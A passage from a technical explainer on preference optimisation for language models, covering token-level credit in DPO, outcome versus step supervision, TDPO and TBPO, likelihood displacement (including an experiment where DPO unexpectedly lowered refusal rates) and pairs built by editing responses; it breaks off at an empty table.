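The credits of the two answers differ by exactly 1, the difference in reward. The token "6" has a credit of zero because the answer was already wrong by that point. A single DPO update does push down the probability of "6", but its log-ratio is zero at the optimum, so the other training pairs must have cancelled that push.

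Rafailov and colleagues' main theorem shows that log-ratios can represent any token-level reward, up to shifts of the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the end. These shifts change neither the best model nor the preferences between responses, so it makes no difference whether the reward comes with "4" and "8" or only with the final full stop.

### Outcome labels against step labels

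A related debate in reinforcement learning is whether to score only the finished answer (outcome supervision) or each step (process supervision). Early results favoured process supervision. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes an experiment by Lightman and colleagues on verifiers, models that check solutions to mathematics problems. Training on human checks of every step improved performance by about 8% compared with training on final answers.

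Outcome labels contain information about steps. According to a theorem in *AutoPSV* (2024), a verifier trained optimally on final-answer labels estimates the chance that each partial solution will lead to a correct answer. If that estimate falls sharply after a step such as "12 pens make 3 packs", a developer can mark the step as an error without asking anyone to label it.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, work out what the coarser label costs in data. They take N sequences with only a total reward for each and fit a reward function for single steps to those totals. For any policy (a rule for choosing actions), the error in its estimated performance is then at most of the order of

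H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R| / δ) / N )

Here H is the number of steps, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all combinations of state and action, of how often the new policy reaches that combination to how often the policy that collected the data did.

Earlier analyses used the same ratio for whole sequences, where it can be far larger. For example, consider a task with 100 yes-or-no decisions, where the state records only the number of the current decision. The old policy generated the data by choosing at random, and the new policy always chooses yes. The new policy chooses yes twice as often at each decision, so C = 2, but it produces the sequence of 100 yeses 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as often.

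It's surprising that the smaller ratio is enough, because errors at different steps can cancel in the total. A fitted reward might be 1 too high at step 3 and 1 too low at step 7, which leaves the total correct. The proof relies on different histories passing through the same state. If many sequences share a state at step 5, the overestimated beginnings appear in the data with many different endings, and some of those sequences would have the wrong total. Accurate totals therefore imply that the sums before and after each frequently visited state are nearly right, apart from offsets that always cancel.

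Jia and colleagues prove a similar bound for DPO, provided that the best policy is among the candidates and that the log-ratios of complete sequences stay within a fixed range. They concede that the bound improves little on earlier ones for language models that generate text token by token. Each state contains all the earlier text, so two different openings never lead to the same state, and C is essentially the ratio for whole sequences. The bound is much tighter than earlier ones only in settings such as robotics, where many routes can lead to the same position.

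Formally, the comparison still holds for text, because in the worst case learning from step rewards also takes a number of examples proportional to C. But at C = 10³⁰, neither guarantee is informative for a dataset of ordinary size. The comparison also holds only "up to polynomial factors", so step labels could still greatly reduce the number of examples needed. If an error bound grows with H^(3/2), ten times as many steps require 1,000 times as many examples for the same guarantee, and a developer might pay for step labels to avoid even a small part of that increase.

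They also show that developers can turn outcomes into step rewards by using rollouts, which are completions sampled from a given point. The reward for a step should be its advantage, the change in expected final reward that the step causes. In the pens example, with plain success rates, "4" would earn 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. These rewards leave the best policy unchanged, whichever policy generates the rollouts. Using the expected reward after the step, here 0.8, without subtracting the earlier value can produce a worse policy. A search for pivotal tokens derives its labels from outcomes in the same way.

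### What a finite set of pairs leaves open

The token-level theorem describes a model that has fitted the preferences between all possible responses. A real dataset contains only a few responses per prompt, and for each pair the loss depends only on the difference between two sums. With β = 0.5, the ideal credits above give the pens pair a margin of 2. The model could reach this margin, and therefore the same loss, either through the right tokens or by shifting each of the fourteen tokens from the divergence point onwards by about 0.14.

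Only other pairs can separate these solutions, such as those in which "packs" occurs equally often on both sides while "4" and "3" do not. How well they do so depends on which responses the dataset contains and how the network generalises across contexts. Rafailov and colleagues accept that, although the learned credit is always correct for some reward function, how close that function comes to the judges' real one depends on the training data.

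Finer pairs remove some of these alternatives directly, whereas a developer who trains on whole responses has to rely on averaging.

### TDPO and TokenRatio

Some researchers have tried to get closer to token-level preferences by changing the loss while keeping ordinary whole-response pairs. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced TDPO, maximise at every prefix the advantage of the next token under the reference model, minus β times the KL divergence at that position. The solution has a separate normalising factor for each prefix, so these factors no longer cancel once the responses diverge. Zeng and colleagues eliminate them by rewriting the formula in terms of advantages, which leaves an extra term in the loss:

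L = −log σ( βM − β [ K(y⁻) − K(y⁺) ] )

K(y) is the KL divergence between the reference model's next-token probabilities and the trained model's, summed over all positions of y. Unlike the log-ratio, it covers the whole vocabulary at each position, including tokens that appear in neither response. The term discourages the trained model from moving further from the reference model on the rejected response than on the preferred one.

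It also encourages drift along the preferred response, which Zeng and colleagues did not want. Their second version, TDPO₂, therefore treats K(y⁺) as a constant when calculating the gradient and multiplies the bracket by α, which they set to 0.5. If the two responses share a prefix, the K terms for the shared tokens still cancel in the value of the loss, but as a side effect of this change, the gradient from the rejected copy remains and pulls the model towards the reference on those tokens.

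They compared the versions on a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured accuracy against the preferred responses in the test set and used entropy to indicate how varied the model's replies were.

| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.43% | 3.196 |
| TDPO₁, as derived | 60.08% | 4.727 |
| TDPO₂, as modified | 67.33% | 4.915 |

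The derived version made replies much more varied but raised accuracy by less than a point. Almost all of the accuracy gain came with the modifications, so that gain only weakly supports the token-level theory behind the method.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, object that TDPO and methods that weight tokens still fit a Bradley-Terry model of whole responses, and only distribute its signal differently over the tokens. Their own method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), applies the Bradley-Terry model at each position. It compares the t-th token of the preferred response, after its own prefix, with the t-th token of the rejected response, after its own prefix. In the simplest member of their family of losses, one pair contributes

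L = −(1/T) × Σ_t log σ( β [ m_t − log w_t ] )

where m_t is the log-ratio of the preferred response's t-th token minus that of the rejected response's t-th token, and T is the length of the shorter response. DPO adds up the token terms and applies the logistic function once. TBPO applies it at every position and averages the results, so a large margin at one token no longer reduces the push on the others. In their experiments Nguyen and colleagues use a more general loss, with a setting that shifts emphasis between confident and uncertain comparisons.

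The weight w_t corrects for the difference between the prefixes. At the fifth position of the pens pair, the loss compares "packs" after "12 pens make 4" with "packs" after "12 pens make 3". The first continuation has better prospects, but only because of the earlier "4". If the preferred prefix is already the better one, w_t is below 1 and the loss pushes less on the next token. With an exact w_t, "packs" would get no credit. Finding the exact value takes too much computation, so one variant, TBPO-Q, trains a small extra network to predict it, and the other, TBPO-A, estimates it from KL divergences.

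The loss rests on the assumption that the winner's token is preferred at every position, but the judge compared only the finished responses. A rejected solution may be better than the preferred one until its last line, in which case most of the token comparisons are mislabelled. Nguyen and colleagues answer that they compare growing prefixes rather than isolated tokens, and that w_t keeps the loss from attributing the whole preference to one step.

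Another problem is that their probability model calculates the chance that one response beats another as the product of the chances at each position. If there are two positions and the winner's token has a 60% chance at each, it wins both with a probability of 0.36 and loses both with a probability of 0.16. The other 48% of cases are mixed, which can't occur in data where every position has the same label. Among the cases that can occur, the winner's token is ahead 69% of the time, and with ten positions this rises to 98%. Unless w_t corrects for this, the fitted token preferences will be much too strong.

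Matching tokens by position is also arbitrary. If one response begins with an extra "So", its later tokens shift by one position, and the loss compares "make" in that response with "4" in the other. If a preferred response has 300 tokens and a rejected one has 100, the last 200 tokens of the preferred response have no influence, even if they contain the answer.

Despite these problems, TBPO did well on benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues trained two models on versions of UltraFeedback and averaged their scores over six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

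| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55.59 | 63.82 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| BPO | 58.29 | 65.72 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 66.82 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 |

BPO applies the same family of losses as TBPO, but to whole responses. It scored below DPO on both models, so the family of losses alone does not explain TBPO's gain. But TBPO also averages over tokens and ignores those past the length of the shorter response. In Lu and colleagues' experiments on length, counting equal numbers of tokens was enough to prevent a collapse, so it could account for part of TBPO's gain. TDPO scored above DPO on one model and below it on the other.

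These differences mostly disappear on a single-token pair. Both tokens follow the same prefix, so the K terms in TDPO₁ cancel, w_t equals 1, and the simplest TBPO loss is identical to the DPO loss. The corrections exist because whole-response pairs compare tokens in different contexts.

### Whether the learned credit is sound

Benchmark scores measure finished answers, so a model can improve on them even when credit is poorly distributed across tokens. A more direct test would compare each token's log-ratio with the change in success rate between rollouts started just before and just after that token.

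Rafailov and colleagues tested this informally with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. One post was about a job interview, and its correct summary mentioned an offer of 38k for an entry-level position. They changed this to 250k and a management position, then coloured each token by its log-ratio. The changed tokens had low log-ratios, while those of the other tokens stayed about the same, even between the two errors. We would expect this pattern if DPO assigned credit to the right tokens, but the researchers chose the errors themselves, and a few examples aren't enough to estimate an error rate. They call for a larger study.

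Rafailov and colleagues also tested a consequence of the theory. If log-ratios contain the value of future states, searching for a high-probability response amounts to searching for a high-reward one. They used beam search, which extends several partial responses at a time and keeps the most probable ones. With five beams, the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 prompts, rose by 10 to 15% compared with one beam. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, which they see as a sign of over-optimising a flawed reward. They report results only for DPO models, so part of the gain may come from beam search itself.

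The most systematic evidence is about whole responses. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model. Both started from the same language model and were trained on the same pairs with the same loss. The explicit model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the complete response, whereas the implicit one uses the probabilities of the individual tokens. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and measured how often each kind ranked unseen pairs correctly.

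The implicit rewards were less reliable when the researchers paraphrased or translated the test responses. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, the implicit rewards did as well as the explicit rewards or better. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards depend more on superficial features of the tokens. They explain this with an analysis of training, which shows that raising the implicit reward of one response may not raise, and may even lower, the reward of another response that says the same thing in different words. After training on "12 pens make 4 packs, so £8", a model's implicit reward for "You need four packs, which cost £8" might not increase.

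Razin and colleagues did not measure the credit of single tokens, but their result bears on the token-level theorem, which derives correct token credit from correct rewards for every complete response. If a paraphrase can change a response's rank, the learned rewards are wrong for many responses, and at least some of the token log-ratios that add up to them must be wrong too.

A model that ranks responses well may still choose tokens poorly. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, but the same language model could not write a single correct cycle. They also prove that, in general, a model can rank correct responses above incorrect ones while its probability of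 writing a correct one grows only by a constant factor. Rafailov and colleagues had cited DPO models' strong results in ranking reasoning answers as an encouraging sign, but this experiment suggests that such results are weak evidence that a model has learned which token to write next.

Finer pairs do not obviously remove the dependence on surface tokens. If a model is trained on a single-token pair that prefers "4" to "3", whether it also becomes more likely to write "four" in a differently worded answer still depends on how the network generalises.

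## Why similar pairs can lower the probability of the preferred completion

DPO lowers its loss by widening the margin between two completions, and it can do this even while the preferred completion becomes less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses as training reduces the loss. The usual explanation is that the completions in a pair are too similar. That is a problem for advocates of finer pairs, because the completions in those pairs are similar by design.

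The toy model of the pens pair gave the preferred answer a probability of 4.7% before training and the rejected answer 3.8%. Here are two ways in which training could change them:

| | Preferred | Rejected | Margin | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.7% | 3.8% | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both fall | 1.0% | 0.01% | 4.39 | 0.497 |
| Preferred rises | 9.4% | 0.094% | 4.39 | 0.497 |

The loss is the same in the last two rows because it depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If both fall, their combined probability drops from 8.5% to 1.0%, and the other 7.5 percentage points go to answers outside the pair. Razin and colleagues call this benign if those answers are as good as the preferred one, such as "You need 4 packs, which cost £8", and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as "12 pens make 5 packs, so £10".

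In mathematics few answers are correct, so almost any displacement does harm. Razin and colleagues suggest that this explains reports of DPO lowering scores on reasoning tests. They take DPO's success on open-ended requests, which have many acceptable replies, as a sign that displacement is often harmless there. How much displacement matters also depends on who wrote the preferred response. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out that a developer who copies a stronger model wants that model's responses to become more probable, but that if both responses came from a model still in training, it is unclear whether the preferred one should become more or less probable.

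### Overlapping gradients

Yuan and colleagues derive a condition for the fall. Write g⁺ for the gradient of the preferred completion's log-probability and g⁻ for that of the rejected one. An update moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻, so for a small step

Δ log π(y⁺ | x) ≈ C × ( ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ )

Δ log π(y⁻ | x) ≈ C × ( g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖² )

where C is the step size times βσ(−βM), which is always positive. The dot product g⁺·g⁻ is large if the same parameter changes would raise both completions. Pushing the rejected one down then drags the preferred one down with it, an effect that Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The preferred completion loses probability whenever g⁺·g⁻ exceeds ‖g⁺‖².

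Suppose ‖g⁺‖² = 4, ‖g⁻‖² = 9 and g⁺·g⁻ = 5. In units of C, the preferred log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one by −4, so the margin grows by 3. If the two lengths are swapped, the preferred log-probability changes by +4 and the rejected one by +1. The margin again grows by 3, but the rejected completion becomes more probable, which is the worse outcome if that completion is unsafe.

The dot product of the two gradients cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so the preferred completion's probability can fall only if the rejected gradient is longer than the preferred one. Yuan and colleagues report that it often is. When they trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, standard DPO tended to lower both log-probabilities. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also found an average fall on held-out pairs.

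### The tokens after an edit

The entanglement condition does not identify which pairs have overlapping gradients. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) gave the first account of this in *Smaug*. They observed the preferred completion's probability fall in controlled settings where the two completions had a small edit distance, meaning that few insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one into the other.

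Pal and colleagues' argument concerns the tokens after the edit. Suppose the preferred answer is "12 pens make 4 packs in total" and the rejected one has "3" in place of "4". The gradients from the tokens before the edit cancel, and training raises the probability of "4" relative to "3". The words "packs in total" follow in both answers, after contexts that differ by one token. If the network represents those contexts in nearly the same way, "packs" is pushed up by the preferred answer and down by the rejected one, each in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of "packs" in that context. Pal and colleagues assume that the model gives the next token a higher probability after the correct word. If "packs" has a probability of 0.95 after "4" and 0.85 after "3", the upward push is 0.05 and the downward push is 0.15, so "packs" becomes less probable overall.

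Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this for a model whose logits are directly trainable. After one step, the tokens before the edit are unchanged, the preferred token at the edit is more likely, and every later token is less likely, so a longer shared ending means a larger total decrease. With the numbers above and only one alternative to "packs", each later token loses 0.01 in units of C. The token "4", which starts at 0.5 while "3" starts at 0.4, gains 0.9, so it would take 90 such later tokens to offset that gain. If the later probabilities were 0.8 and 0.5 instead, eight would be enough.

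The gain at the edit also shrinks as training succeeds. Once "4" has reached 0.95 and "3" has dropped to 0.01, a further step adds only 0.06, and six tokens of the first kind can cancel it. The effect depends on how much the model's confidence in the later words differs between the two completions. It disappears in the original toy model, where "packs" has a probability of 0.9 after either number. A wrong number in a sentence that still reads naturally may hardly change the model's confidence in the words that follow.

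Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small on a dataset of positive and negative tweets. The preferred answer named the right sentiment and the rejected answer the wrong one, and they varied only the wording. With the single-word answer "Positive", the log-probability of the preferred answer rose during training. With "Positive sentiment" it fell, and with "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" it fell further. The gradients of the two answers pointed in opposing directions in the single-word format, but overlapped more in the longer formats as the shared ending grew. This is good evidence that a shared ending can cause displacement, though it comes from one small model and a task with two possible answers.

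Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty inside the logistic function. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, the loss is

L = −log σ( βM − λ × max(0, −R⁺) )

where R⁺ is the log-ratio of the preferred completion and λ sets the strength of the penalty. While the preferred completion is at least as probable as it was under the reference, R⁺ is not negative and the loss is ordinary DPO. Once it drops below, the weight on its gradient rises from β to β + λ. On TL;DR, this loss raised the preferred log-probability consistently.

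### Similar hidden embeddings

Razin and colleagues trace displacement to the network's internal representation of the text. At each position, a language model computes a vector h, the hidden embedding, from the prompt and the tokens so far. Every token z in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, W_z, called its unembedding, and the token's logit is the dot product W_z·h. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score of the pair is

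CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher CHES score predicts a larger fall in the preferred completion's probability. The formula has the same form as the entanglement condition, with embeddings in place of gradients. In Razin and colleagues' analysis, which treats hidden embeddings as freely trainable, the overlap of the gradients includes the dot product of every hidden embedding in one response with every hidden embedding in the other, each multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. They found that these coefficients are mostly positive, and setting them all to 1 gives CHES. A developer can therefore estimate the overlap by running the model once over each response, without computing any gradients.

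The score depends strongly on the lengths of the responses. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the dot products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive. If every hidden embedding were the same vector of length 1, a preferred response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 200 would score 100 × 200 − 100² = 10,000. With the lengths swapped, the score would be −20,000. In the high-scoring pairs in the real data, the rejected response tended to be longer.

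To compare CHES with edit distance, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by each measure. They took 512 pairs from around each of five points in each ranking, from the least to the most similar, and trained a separate model on each subset. They used language models of 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters, with three runs each, and repeated the comparison on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm. In every model, the CHES ranking matched the size of the change in the preferred responses' probability, which fell severely after training on the highest-scoring pairs and rose after training on the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance had no such relation to the change. The preferred responses gained probability at almost every point in its ranking, and the few falls were minor.

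The accounts conflict on ordinary data. Pal and colleagues' explanation implies that the pairs with the smallest edits should lower the preferred completion's probability most, and they did not. This does not refute their mechanism, because both datasets consist of whole-response pairs, few of which differ in one word and then continue identically for many tokens. Some of the most similar pairs also teach the model nothing. Yang and colleagues print an UltraFeedback pair in which both responses are "Female." Such a pair has a gradient and a CHES score of exactly zero.

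That last point also shows that CHES does not measure similarity in the everyday sense. Two nearly identical responses score close to zero, while a rambling rejected response about the same subject can score far higher. Edit distance fails as a general predictor, but we can't tell from the experiment how well CHES would rank edited pairs, or how much better it predicts than simply comparing lengths.

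### Single tokens after the same prefix

A single-token pair has no shared ending, so Pal and colleagues' mechanism cannot operate. Its preferred token can still lose probability. Rearranging Razin and colleagues' formula for this case gives the rate at which the token's log-probability changes, up to a positive factor:

(1 − p⁺ + p⁻) × ‖h‖² + (W⁺ − W̄)·(W⁺ − W⁻)

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the two tokens, W⁺ and W⁻ are their unembeddings, and W̄ is the average unembedding of the whole vocabulary, weighted by probability. The ‖h‖² term comes from changes to the unembeddings and is never negative. If the hidden embedding is fixed, this is the only term, so the preferred token's probability cannot fall. This was the case at the divergence point in the toy model.

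In a real network, training also moves h in the direction W⁺ − W⁻, which changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary. For example, if the unembeddings lie along one line, with "Never" at 3, "No" at 2 and "Yes" at −2, training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h in the negative direction. A shift of 0.5 lowers the logit of "Never" by 1.5 and that of "No" by 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the three tokens started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, they end at 0.02, 0.52 and 0.46. The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown, but both have become less likely, and the probability they lost has gone to "Yes", the opposite answer.

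Razin and colleagues observed this when they trained models to agree or disagree with statements in one token. They briefly fine-tuned a model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen statement at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Other tokens that gained |
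|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | mainly other spellings of "Yes" |

The last case is benign, because the probability went to the same word in lower case or with a space before it. The harmful cases are those in which the two tokens had similar meanings. A developer who marks "4" as preferred to "3" after "12 pens make" therefore can't assume that "4" will become more probable. If the unembeddings of digits lay in order along a line, moving away from "3" would favour "5" even more than "4".

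In Yuan and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2, the probability of the preferred single token rose instead of falling. Their theorem for single tokens assumes frozen hidden embeddings, so it cannot rule out the falls that Razin and colleagues found. Different starting probabilities may explain part of the difference, since a token that fine-tuning has already raised to 0.99 can hardly rise further.

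For longer responses, the number of pairs also matters. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that one gradient step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one. It also raised the probability of a response similar in meaning to the preferred one. One step on a batch of pairs lowered the probability of many of the preferred responses, which they attribute partly to training on one response changing the probability of others. In the single-token case, Razin and colleagues prove that a pair from another prompt can lower the probability of the preferred token even if that pair contains neither token from the original pair.

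### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer an explanation based only on the rejected response. Suppose a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down only the last. The other logits rise in proportion to their tokens' probabilities, so the most probable token gets the largest boost. After a step of size 2, the probabilities are about 0.75, 0.21, 0.04 and 0.0005. The two middle tokens have become less likely, although training did not push them down directly. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and propose that it is why running DPO for too long makes even the desired responses less likely.

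The effect is strongest when the rejected response was already improbable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper on models that handle both images and text, attributes the effect to such "easy negatives", for which the loss is small but the factor that should shrink the gradient often does not shrink it enough.

Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot cause displacement in the setting where Ren and Sutherland analysed it, a linear model with single-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding. DPO raises the preferred token's logit while lowering the rejected token's. If the preferred token is the one at 0.30, its logit rises by 2, the rejected token's logit falls by 2, and the other two logits stay the same. The preferred token's probability then rises to 0.76.

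The objection is sound for two tokens after the same prefix but weaker for whole responses. After the responses diverge, nothing in the same context offsets the push against a rejected token, so squeezing can occur there and spread to other contexts through the shared parameters. Razin and colleagues claim only that squeezing does not fully explain displacement. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still analyses DPO with fixed features, on the ground that several patterns found in this simple setting also appear in fine-tuning real language models.

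### Training a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues' main experiment shows how displacement can affect a model's behaviour. They tried to make two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B Instruct, refuse more of the unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench test. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model being trained, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose between responses with the same label. They trained on 85% of the requests and kept the rest for testing.

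DPO lowered the refusal rate, which it was meant to raise. On the training requests, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on the test requests. Both models already refused most of the time, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training lowered the probability of the rejected refusal, but the probability of the preferred one fell too, and some of the lost probability went to harmful replies. The refusal rate also dropped when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals.

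These were independently sampled whole responses rather than edits of each other, so even coarse pairs without shared wording can cause displacement.

The remedy that worked best was to discard data. To remove the influence of length, Razin and colleagues divided the sums in CHES by the number of tokens, then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Discarding at least 85% of the pairs is wasteful, although here the discarded pairs had taken only some sampling to produce. The filter mostly removed pairs in which both responses were of the same type, so a simpler rule that kept only pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal might have done nearly as well. With edited or single-token pairs, any similarity filter risks removing the contrasts that the developer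 built the pairs to teach.

### Changing the loss

Other remedies keep all the pairs and give the preferred completion more weight. The simplest subtracts λ log π(y⁺ | x) from the loss, which amounts to continuing supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Razin and colleagues prove that this term adds λ‖g⁺‖² to the rate at which the preferred log-probability changes. In the refusal experiment, adding the term prevented the drop but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

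Yang and colleagues' DPO-Shift instead reduces the weight of the rejected response by multiplying its log-ratio by a number f between 0 and 1, which is either fixed or changes steadily during training. Dutulescu and colleagues' GAW-PO makes a similar reduction token by token. The earlier example, with ‖g⁺‖² = 4, ‖g⁻‖² = 9 and g⁺·g⁻ = 5, shows the drawback of such changes. All figures are in units of C.

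| Loss | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.75 | +0.25 | −1.75 | +2 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = β/2 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = β | +3 | +1 | +2 |

Every alternative to standard DPO widens the margin more slowly, and too strong a penalty makes the rejected completion more probable. Yuan and colleagues suggest setting the ratio of the weights to ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖, here 1.5, which always makes the preferred completion more probable and the rejected one less probable. But this requires the length of each gradient, and ordinary DPO training computes only the difference between the two gradients.

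Yang and colleagues checked the signs on UltraFeedback's test pairs with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. The two gradients had a positive dot product in 71.4% of pairs, so a lower weight on the rejected response would help the preferred response in those pairs and hurt it in the rest. The lower weight would also slow the growth of the margin in 81.7% of pairs. Yang and colleagues recommend values of f close to 1, and report that DPO-Shift can beat standard DPO on MT-Bench, a conversation test, and in direct comparisons of replies.

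Unequal weights have another drawback for finer pairs, because the gradients on the shared prefix no longer cancel. With f = 0.75, a quarter of the preferred copy's gradient remains on every shared token. For a step pair with a 300-token opening, much of the update would then come from text that is the same in both completions. An added likelihood term also leaves a gradient on the shared tokens, and it trains the model to imitate the whole preferred response. This is undesirable if the response is worse than what the model could write itself, as in the Olmo 3 test where fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone lowered the average score.

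Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty for leaving the reference model. The KL divergence belongs to a family of measures called f-divergences, each defined by a function f(t) of the ratio t = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). For the KL divergence f(t) = t log t. Replacing it with another suitable function gives the loss

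L = −log σ( β f′(t⁺) − β f′(t⁻) )

where f′ is the derivative of f, and t⁺ and t⁻ are the ratios for the preferred and the rejected response. Pipano and colleagues prove that the same loss also follows from a weaker objective, which penalises drift only on the responses in the dataset and ignores it on all others. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it, the best solution to this weaker objective lowers every response in the dataset to at most c times its reference probability, where c is the value of t at which f is smallest. For t log t, c is 1/e, or about 0.37. The preferred pens answer would drop from 4.7% to 1.7% or less. This shows that the DPO loss permits displacement, though not that training will arrive at that solution.

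The remedy is a function whose minimum lies at 1 or above. Pipano and colleagues choose f(t) = (log t)²/2, which has its minimum at exactly 1, and call the method SquaredPO. It works like DPO but replaces β with β/t for each response, so if the preferred response falls to half its reference probability, this value doubles. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs and report less displacement than with DPO and competitive results on standard tests.

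The function also limits how far the preferred response's probability can rise. Its derivative, (log t)/t, peaks at t = e and then declines, so once the preferred response is about 2.7 times as probable as under the reference, the loss starts to lower it. A 200-token reply reaches this limit when each token's log-probability has risen by only 0.005 on average. The limit has no effect on a single token that starts at a probability of 0.5, because that probability can at most double.

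## Pairs made by editing a few words

Several research teams deliberately create pairs of similar responses, although training on them can lower the probability of the preferred response. If the two responses differ by only a few words, those words should be the reason for the preference.

Suppose a judge prefers "£8. You need 4 packs at £2 each." to "12 pens make 3 packs, so £6." The correct answer also puts the price first, addresses the reader as "you" and mentions the cost of a pack. The label applies to the whole answer, so DPO rewards these features along with the arithmetic. If an editor corrects the wrong answer to "12 pens make 4 packs, so £8.", only two tokens change. The other words stay in the loss, but they appear in both responses, so the updates to their probabilities mostly cancel.

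### How editors build the pairs

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) used human editors to try to stop a model that describes images from hallucinating, or mentioning things that are not in the picture. Annotators corrected each wrong segment in the model's responses. The corrected version became the preferred response and the original the rejected one. The 1,400 responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments, most often about objects, positions or numbers.

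Yu and colleagues divide the difference between two responses into the behaviour that makes one better (the signal), shallow features that happen to correlate with the label (gradient bias), and random variation in wording (gradient noise). Correcting a response should produce a pair that differs mostly in the signal. Corrections are also easier to agree on than rankings, since annotators often could not decide which of two long descriptions was better when each had its own mistakes. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) similarly calls for finer credit assignment because hallucinations often make up only a small part of an otherwise faithful response. But human correction is expensive, and the survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this limits its use on large and diverse datasets.

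A stronger model can do the editing instead. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) call their version CLAIR in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model they wanted to improve, answered each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo revised the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. In their printed example, the revision corrects the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three, but it also adds a remark unrelated to the error, about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital".

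*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces BMC, a method that starts from pairs of independent responses. GPT-4 is prompted to repair the rejected response, using the preferred one as a guide. The repaired text then replaces the original preferred response. For the two pens answers above, GPT-4 would see from the preferred answer that the price is £8 and write "12 pens make 4 packs, so £8."

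An editor could also work in the opposite direction, damaging a good response. Jiang and colleagues compared both directions, with and without the other response as a guide. The table shows average accuracy on question answering and mathematics, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Response that the editor changes | Questions | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
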